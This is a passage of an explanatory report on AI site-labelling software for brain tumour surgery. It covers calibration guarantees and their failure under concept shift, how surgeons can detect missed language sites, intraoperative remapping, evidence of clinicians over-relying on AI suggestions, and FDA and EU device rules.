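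The guarantee is also an average over all sites, most of which are harmless, so software could meet it while missing every language site. Researchers can fix this by calibrating on positive sites alone, which guarantees a minimum sensitivity. To guarantee a sensitivity of 1 − α, they need at least (1 − α)/α positive sites. With fewer, the software can meet the guarantee only by flagging every site. They would need 19 positive sites for 95% sensitivity and 58 for 98.3%, which keeps the risk of missing at least one site below 5% in a patient with three language sites. The glioblastoma group in the UCSF poster had 20 positive sites, and some were needed to train the classifier.

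The guarantee does not hold under concept shift, because the same measurements no longer imply the same chance of function. Suppose a tumour's vessels make a working speech site look inactive on fMRI, and the model gives it a 2% chance of being positive. The label "positive" then scores 0.98, above the 0.7 cutoff, so the software returns only "negative". If every speech site near the tumour looks like this, the software will miss all of them, and its output will still look normal.

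The surgeon can detect this failure by comparing the labels with the first stimulation results. If a tool finds 80% of positive sites and its misses are independent, it has a 4% chance of missing both of the first two positive sites in a patient. A tool that finds 30% has a 49% chance of missing both. Two early misses are therefore a good reason to ignore the tool's "clear" labels for the rest of the operation. This check works only if the surgeon's early tests include some sites the tool labeled clear.

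### Fresh scans and remapping during surgery

A new scan before each operation shows the current cavity and tumour, but Briggs and colleagues warn that swelling soon after surgery makes it almost impossible to trace tracts near the tumour's edges. Waiting for the swelling to clear gives a better picture, though by then the tumour may have grown back or radiotherapy may have altered the white matter.

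Some teams make a new map during the operation. *Real-Time Motor Cortex Mapping for the Safe Resection of Glioma* used resting-state fMRI before and during surgery to map the motor cortex in 30 patients with brain tumours. It also examined whether the type of anaesthesia and the cavity left by the tumour affected image quality.

A scan at this stage can correct for brain shift because it shows the brain in its new position. It still has the other weaknesses of resting-state fMRI, including uncoupling. Motor cortex is also easier to locate than language areas. The map starts to go out of date as soon as the surgeon resumes cutting. The method requires an MRI scanner in or beside the operating theatre, so it is least available in the hospitals that also lack awake surgery.

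### Over-reliance and device rules

Stimulation can reveal a wrong label only if the surgeon is willing to doubt the label. Some of the clearest evidence on whether doctors doubt AI suggestions comes from radiology. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

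Surgeons may behave differently from radiologists, especially when they can test a label within seconds. But they cannot see whether a patch of cortex supports speech, whereas a radiologist can at least look for the abnormality in the image. As a simple precaution, the surgeon can mark the sites to test before looking at the software's labels, then add any that the software flags.

US regulators have so far addressed performance in different patient groups mainly through recommendations. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, with advice on validation, usability and transparency, including a sample "model card" that summarises a model for its users. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the draft refers to sensitivity, specificity, predictive values, repeatability and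 results for subgroups. A surgeon would need these figures, but the draft is nonbinding, so it does not oblige a company to report accuracy for each tumour type.

The document was still a draft in May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*). In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Clearances can still state limits for individual products. The clearance for Cirrus does, so a surgeon who used Cirrus instead of stimulation would exceed its stated purpose.

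The FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI devices, and in August it asked for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's proposal to rate a device by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. The proposal would not cover the labelling tools described here, because they are not generative, but the same scale would still rate their uses differently. Software that replaces stimulation acts much more independently than software that suggests where to stimulate.

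The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires companies to support their claims with a clinical evaluation and to state warnings and limits of use in the instructions, but it does not specifically require accuracy figures for each type of tumour. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires instructions to describe performance for specific groups of people where appropriate, and requires developers to help users stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the software. These AI Act duties will not apply to AI in medical devices before August 2027.
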